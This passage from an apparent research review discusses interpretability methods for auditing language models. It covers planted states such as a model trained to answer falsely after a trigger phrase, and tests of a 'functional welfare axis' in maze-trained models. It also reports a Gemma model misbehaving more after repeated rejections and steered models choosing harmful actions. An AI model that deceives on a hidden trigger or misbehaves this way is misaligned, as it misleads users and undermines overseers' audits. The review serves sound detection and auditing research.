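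| Information beyond the ten decisions | No explanation trained | Correct explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |

In tests on models where the researchers knew the right answer, relevance patching, which estimates how much each part of the prompt contributed to the answer, was the most useful tool except when the model explained itself correctly. The other tools seem to have failed because they picked up what the prompt mentioned rather than what the model used. Which fact a score referred to explained 47% of the variation in logit-lens scores, and whether the decision depended on that fact explained only another 2%. For relevance patching, the figures were 3%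 and 56%.

### Do planted states resemble natural ones?

A method that finds planted states may still miss natural ones. Fine-tuning a model on a single behaviour could make that behaviour unusually strong or encode it in an unusually simple way. Minder and colleagues found that such training leaves traces in a model's activations even on unrelated text. A state that developed gradually in ordinary training might not leave these traces.

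In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether the strength of a planted behaviour explains how easy it is to find. They planted three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines in any military context, in models with about 1 billion parameters. They used seven training recipes and adjusted each so that the habit appeared about equally often. Detection still varied widely between recipes. Mixing in unrelated training data, which should make the training more natural, lowered the success of activation oracles in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

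The recipe closest to natural development built the habit into the data for one of the model's original training stages, instead of adding it afterwards. It often produced the hardest models to interpret. Habits a model learned by imitating another model's answers were also hard to find. Activation oracles identified them 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% for habits trained in directly. These results support the objection, at least for small models and harmless habits, because the way a model encodes a habit seems to depend on how it acquired the habit as well as on how strongly it shows it.

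Zhong and colleagues argue that failures on planted states are still informative, because methods that struggle in such a simple setting are unlikely to solve the harder problem of auditing real models. But Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that planting a state can also make it harder to read, by damaging the model. Across 19 of the models with harmless habits, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). They also retrained 80 of the decision-tree models with a gentler method, and the logit lens tended to improve most where general abilities had recovered most. The logit lens's poor results in the table may therefore partly reflect damage from fine-tuning.

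A method's failure on a planted model is good evidence against the method only if the model is otherwise normal. Wang and colleagues recommend checking that the model has kept its knowledge and conversational ability, that its reasoning looks like the original model's, and that its activations on unrelated text don't reveal the planted behaviour. The last check assumes that natural states leave no such traces, which nobody has established.

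A planted behaviour may also be simpler than the state it stands for. Smith and colleagues compare a model trained to answer falsely after a trigger phrase to a dog that whines at the door because whining gets it into the garden. The dog misleads its owner, but perhaps without any idea of what the owner believes. A detector could catch such reflexes but miss planned deception, or the reverse. To help tell the two apart, researchers can change what the model has reason to believe about its audience and check whether its behaviour adapts.

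Donnelly and colleagues avoid part of this problem because they planted only a signal for the state. The original model already distinguished many tests from ordinary requests, so their training did not have to create that distinction, though it may have sharpened or narrowed it.

Shenoy and colleagues also tested a case closer to naturally occurring states. They normally trained their add-on on one model and then used it to detect behaviours introduced by later fine-tuning. For two planted behaviours, the add-on reported correctly in 22% and 26% of responses. When the model already had the behaviour before they trained the add-on, the rates fell to 8% and 10%. Tests on newly planted behaviours may therefore understate the error rates for states that a model has had all along.

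Researchers could find out how weak a state can be before a method misses it by planting the same state at several strengths. Wang and colleagues' technique for limiting damage offers a way to do this. They average the weights of the original and altered models,

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{altered}},$$

where $q$ runs from 0 (the original model) to 1 (the fully altered one). Testers who did not know $q$ could examine models across this range, made with several training recipes, and report misses at each strength alongside false alarms at $q = 0$. Because behaviour may not weaken in proportion to $q$, they would also have to measure how strongly each model still showed it.

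## Combining the evidence: a good-outcome direction before and after reinforcement learning

Researchers who plant a state in a model know in advance what their tests should find, but for a state that arose in ordinary training, they have to combine several imperfect tests, which may disagree. One example is the claim that reinforcement learning recruits a "functional welfare axis", a direction said to represent how well things are going for the model relative to its goals.

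### The functional welfare axis

Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *How's it going?*, trained several language models to move through a maze made of emoji with no obvious emotional associations. Landing on a ruler earned a reward, landing on a card index brought a penalty, and receipts marked the ordinary path. After training, the researchers averaged the activations for moves that ended on each kind of tile. If $\bar a_G$, $\bar a_M$ and $\bar a_P$ are the averages for reward, punishment and path, the reward vector is

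$$v_G = \bar a_G - \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar a_M + \bar a_P),$$

and the punishment vector $v_M$ swaps the roles of $G$ and $M$.

They then tested both vectors outside the maze. The punishment vector promoted words about failure and aligned with negative emotion concepts. Steering with it produced negative self-reports, uncertainty, refusals and excessive backtracking, while steering with the reward vector had the opposite effects. Andy Han adds in his summary of *How's it going?* that the axis distinguished correct from incorrect answers to mathematics and general-knowledge questions, even among answers with similar confidence.

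The effects remained when the researchers swapped the rewarded and punished emoji, so the emoji did not cause them. The vectors also worked in models that had not been trained on the maze, and the same effects appeared in models with only pretraining. Han and colleagues therefore concluded that reinforcement learning uses an existing axis rather than creating one. If so, the direction is not new, though the way the model uses it might be. Most of the effects also appeared after supervised fine-tuning, so those effects are not specific to reinforcement learning.

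The two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions, but some of that opposition could come from how they were computed. If the three averages were equally far apart, $v_G$ and $v_M$ would have a cosine similarity of −0.5 even without an axis of good and bad. Subtracting only the path average is a harder test, because equally spaced averages would then give +0.5. Han reports that the vectors remained nearly opposite in that test too.

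A replication by davidafrica, in *functional-wellbeing*, found an average late-layer cosine of −0.86 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and −0.54 for a 4-billion one. The −0.54 is close to what the triangle would give. A Llama model that did not master the maze had a cosine of +0.09. Davidafrica also warns against reporting the lowest cosine over all layers, because the difference between the emoji is enough to make early-layer values strongly negative in every model.

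### An unavoidable wind

Steering cannot show which of several related things the axis represents. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, found a direction with similar effects in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, using conversations in which a model guesses a hidden rule and receives feedback. Steering towards low value made the model backtrack, and steering towards high value made it more confident. They interpret the direction as the model's estimate of whether its current approach will succeed. In a word-choice task, raising the value of one option in the user's message did not make the model choose it more often. This result fits the view that the direction represents confidence better than the view that it represents a liking for that option.

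Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, tested the more specific interpretation that such a direction measures how good the actual outcome is. If so, two episodes with the same known outcome should give the same reading, however the model learned the outcome.

In the experiment, the model makes 15 moves in an 11-by-11 text maze. According to the instructions, one kind of tile adds 15 points and another subtracts 15. Partway through, a wind carries the model onto one of these tiles, whatever moves it chooses. In an announced episode, a message three steps earlier names the tile. Its unannounced twin has the same maze and wind but no message. The twins also share random draws, so their text is identical until the announcement.

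After the wind, a "receipt" shows the change in the model's score, either as a signed number or in words ("The wind event added fifteen points to your score"). All the models identified with perfect accuracy whether the score had gone up or down. The researchers replayed recorded moves and swapped which tile was the good one, so the outcome could not be inferred from location. They computed a difference of means between good and bad outcomes on 100 maze layouts and tested it on 200 others.

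To measure how well a direction transfers from one condition to another, they used the retained excess:

$$\text{retained excess} = \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{transfer}} - 0.5}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{same}} - 0.5}.$$

In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, a direction fitted on announced episodes had an AUROC of 0.830 on other announced episodes and 0.580 on unannounced ones. Both sets of test episodes had a numeric receipt. The retained excess is $(0.580-0.5)/(0.830-0.5) = 0.24$, so the direction lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

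### Wording and history

When the researchers fitted the direction on numeric receipts and tested it on verbal ones, it retained at least 0.87 of its excess AUROC (the amount above 0.5) in all four models. This is good evidence that the direction does not just respond to a plus or minus sign. However, the retained ratio is unreliable when the original signal is weak. In a Gemma model, for example, the ratio was 1.6 because AUROC rose from 0.579 to 0.626. Transfer from verbal to numeric receipts was less consistent, with the direction retaining 0.69 of its excess in the small Qwen model and 0.37 in Gemma.

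History mattered much more. With a numeric receipt in both histories, the direction fitted on announced episodes kept only 0.24 to 0.55 of its excess on unannounced ones. These figures probably overstate the loss, because announced episodes mention the outcome twice, which makes good and bad easier to separate with any direction. In the small Qwen model, even a direction fitted on unannounced episodes reached only 0.670 on them. Relative to that score, the direction fitted on announced episodes kept $0.080/0.170 = 0.47$ of the available excess. The same calculation gives about half for two of the other models and all of it for Gemma, whose signal was weak.

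Editing the transcripts gave more direct evidence. Li and colleagues replaced the announcement in each recorded episode with the one from the episode with the opposite outcome and left everything else unchanged. If $D_0$ and $D_e$ are the average gaps between good and bad episodes before and after an edit, the flipped fraction is

$$f = 1 - \frac{D_e}{D_0},$$

which is 0 if the edit changes nothing, 1 if it removes the gap and 2 if it fully reverses it. One turn after the wind, swapping the announcement gave 1.09. Swapping the sentence about where the wind had carried the model gave only 0.18.

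This comparison favours the announcement because these transcripts had no receipt. The landing sentence gave only a coordinate, though the next line still stated the true location. The experiment shows that the reading depends on the remembered announcement, but not that an announcement would outweigh an explicit statement of the outcome. A false announcement followed by a correct receipt would test whether it does.

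The timing is also evidence against the direction tracking only the realised outcome, because good and bad episodes separated as soon as the announcement arrived, before the wind. The gap then widened as the wind approached in three of the four models, as it would if they gave more weight to nearer rewards, but it narrowed in Gemma.

### Steering works, but removal changes little

To test steering, the researchers measured how far a bad announcement normally moves the small Qwen model's activations along the direction, then injected a shift of that size into unannounced episodes. The injection changed 3.8% of the model's moves (95% interval 2.4% to 5.4%), while each of eight random directions changed at most 1%. The direction can therefore affect behaviour, but a real bad announcement changed about 41% of moves, so most of the announcement's effect must come from something other than the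 shift along this direction. An injection six times as large changed about half of the moves, so a study that used only that strength would have made the direction look far more important.

Removing the direction had little effect. Good and bad announcements led to different moves on 31.3% of turns before removal and 30.3% after removal at one layer. Removal at three layers reduced the distance between the two distributions of moves by only 1.8%, with an interval that included zero. Before training in the maze, the model therefore responds to steering along the direction but relies on it little at these layers. It could still recover the information from earlier tokens or through other layers.

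### The same tests after maze training

Li and colleagues then trained the small Qwen model in the maze used by Han and colleagues and repeated the tests. They did two training runs with different settings, and ran only some of the tests on the second.

| Test | Before training | Main run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained excess, numeric to verbal receipt | 0.87 | 0.97 | Not reported |
| Retained excess, announced to unannounced, numeric receipt | 0.24 | 0.40 | Not reported |
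| Same, without a receipt | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| Direction's share in predicting remaining return | 0.033 | 0.376 | 0.088 |
| Reduction in the announcement's effect after removal at three layers | 1.8% | 19.3% | Not reported |
| Moves changed by injection | 3.8% | 1.0% | Not reported |

The remaining return is the number of points still to come, calculated from the rules of the maze. The researchers predicted it from the direction together with other information, such as position and turn number, then left the direction out. The direction's share is the resulting loss in explained variation, divided by the total explained:

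$$\text{share} = \frac{R^2_{\text{full}} - R^2_{\text{without direction}}}{R^2_{\text{full}}}.$$

Before training, the full prediction explained 20.4% of the variation, of which the direction contributed 0.7 percentage points. After the main run, the direction contributed 9.8 points out of 26.0. The researchers had decided in advance that a share of at least 10% of the explained variation would count as substantial. The main run clearly passed. The second run's share was 8.8%, but its interval included 10%.

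The second run used an eighth as many prompts per update and learned less. Its average reward rose from about −40 to −20, while the main run reached −4. Stronger coupling to future reward may therefore depend on how well the model has learned the maze. With one run for each setting, chance differences between runs could also explain the gap.

Causal dependence rose from about 2% to 19% partly because the trained model responded less to announcements in the first place, which makes any reduction larger as a percentage. In absolute terms, removing the direction reduced the distance by 0.0097 more than removing random directions before training, and by 0.0217 more afterwards. The interval for the difference before training just reaches zero, while the one after training is clearly above it. Training probably increased the model's reliance on the direction, but the absolute effect only roughly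 doubled.

Injection, by contrast, changed fewer moves after training. This is consistent with the greater reliance, since a steering effect can shrink just because a model's choices have become harder to change. The trained model's behaviour was much more fixed, with announced and unannounced twins that had the same outcome making identical moves in 68% of pairs, up from 30%.

### The interpretation that survives

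The results support the claim that the direction carries information about outcomes and value, and that it became more closely tied to future reward and to the model's choices during the main training run. They count against the stricter claim that its reading measures how good the realised outcome is, because even after that run, swapping the announcement flipped 0.70 of the gap.

Someone who thinks valence depends on expectation could accept this history effect. The same bad news may feel different to someone who has known for days that it was coming than to someone who hears it without warning. Goldenberg and Gross give a similar explanation for the varied neural patterns of human emotions, that people assemble each emotion anew by appraising the situation. A representation that worked this way could give different readings for the same outcome.

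But such a theory should also predict the direction of the effect. In one influential account of reward learning, the brain signals the prediction error, which is the reward received minus the reward expected:

$$\delta = r - \mathbb{E}[r].$$

If good and bad winds are equally likely, an unannounced wind gives a prediction error of +15 or −15, while a fully expected one gives an error of 0. A simple signal of surprise should therefore separate good from bad better in unannounced episodes. In the small Qwen model, the direction separated them worse, with an AUROC of 0.670 in unannounced episodes and 0.830 in announced ones. So the direction does not look like a simple signal of surprise. The result could reflect a richer appraisal, or a memory of the announcement with no evaluation of it.

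Peiris raises this problem for emotion vectors. In one episode from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the vectors shifted from desperation to satisfaction as the model presented an incorrect proof. Peiris thinks they tracked changes in the situation, and warns that giving every step a separate emotional explanation would make the emotion hypothesis hard to falsify. But the model might have believed its proof was correct, and satisfaction would then fit a state that represents how things are going relative to the model's goals. Choosing between these interpretations would require knowing what the model believed about the proof.

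Another experiment supports the idea of an old direction acquiring a new use. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, had models write about two meaningless "zones" without steering. They then had each model reprocess its text, steering it only during the passages about one zone, turned the steering off, and asked it to choose a zone. In five of seven models, positive steering robustly led the model to choose that zone more often, and negative steering led it to choose that zone less often. The effect was nearly absent in the base version of one OLMo model and emerged mainly when developers trained it on preferences between answers.

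However, the effect was about as large when the passages described another person's visit. The steering therefore seems to have changed how the model represented the zone, and the model's choices don't show that it remembered a good or bad state of its own. Berg and Kaiser also built their direction from emotional passages, so their result supports the general pattern in the maze study but doesn't show that both studies measured the same state.

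### Weighing agreement and conflict

Agreement between tests is useful only if the tests could have disagreed. By Bayes's rule, three independent results that each favour one interpretation over another by 3 to 1 multiply its odds relative to the other by 27. If all three tests use the same flawed prompts, they could fail together, and their results may provide little more evidence than one. Steering the model towards "bad" and seeing it backtrack does little to distinguish low welfare from low confidence, because both predict backtracking. The announced and unannounced twins are more informative because the two interpretations predict different results for them.

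A new control can change how researchers interpret an effect even if the effect remains. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) steered models along a direction for pain and offered them buttons with harmful consequences. They stated in an earlier title that models "act to relieve" self-directed harm. But steered models also pressed harmful buttons that offered them nothing, and when one 32-billion-parameter model had to choose between a harmful and a harmless deletion, it chose the harmful one 94% of the time. In the current version, they conclude that steering mostly disrupts the avoidance of harm, and they no longer mention relief in the title.

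When results conflict, it helps to check whether they test the same claim and whether the failed test was sensitive enough to detect an effect. Injection and removal in the maze test different claims, so both results can be correct. Sensitivity is the issue in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026), in which Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues repeatedly rejected a Gemma model's answers and then gave it chances to misbehave. After seven rejections, misbehaviour rose from 49% to 65%, and probes for frustration and desperation predicted it. Yet steering towards desperation lowered misbehaviour by 4.0 percentage points, about as much as steering in a random direction. The researchers consider this weak evidence against a causal role for desperation because their steering was slight.

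Sometimes the indicators still disagree, and *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* distinguishes two such cases. If training removes frustrated language but every other indicator stays negative, the model has probably just stopped expressing the state. If only some of the other indicators improve, it may be wrong to attribute any single welfare state to the model. Jhaveri and colleagues similarly suggest a family of related states, because all their indicators moved towards distress but peaked in different settings. They report each indicator separately, since an average would have hidden these differences.

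Their published scorecard counts two of their three tests as partial passes. In the third test, the fine-tuned models misbehaved less than the original when given the same conversation histories. This shows that fine-tuning changed more than the tone of their writing. But most of the improvement also appeared after neutral conversations, so the result is weaker evidence that fine-tuning reduced a state caused by rejection.

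### What to report

A report on a new internal state should let readers repeat this weighing. It needs at least six things:

- *Claim*: the model version that has the state, the version that lacks it, and the kind of evidence offered. "Maze training made this model rely more on an existing direction" is easier to test than "maze training gave it welfare".
- *Rivals*: the other interpretations, such as confidence or memory of an announcement, and a result that each would predict differently.
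- *Nulls*: scores for earlier checkpoints, random directions of equal size and, where relevant, networks with random weights.
- *Seeds*: the number of training runs and the result of each, including the 0.088 as well as the 0.376.
- *Uncertainty*: intervals for the differences between versions, with the original scores beside any ratio such as retained excess.
- *Failed tests*: every planned test that gave no effect or the opposite effect, and the smallest effect it could have detected.
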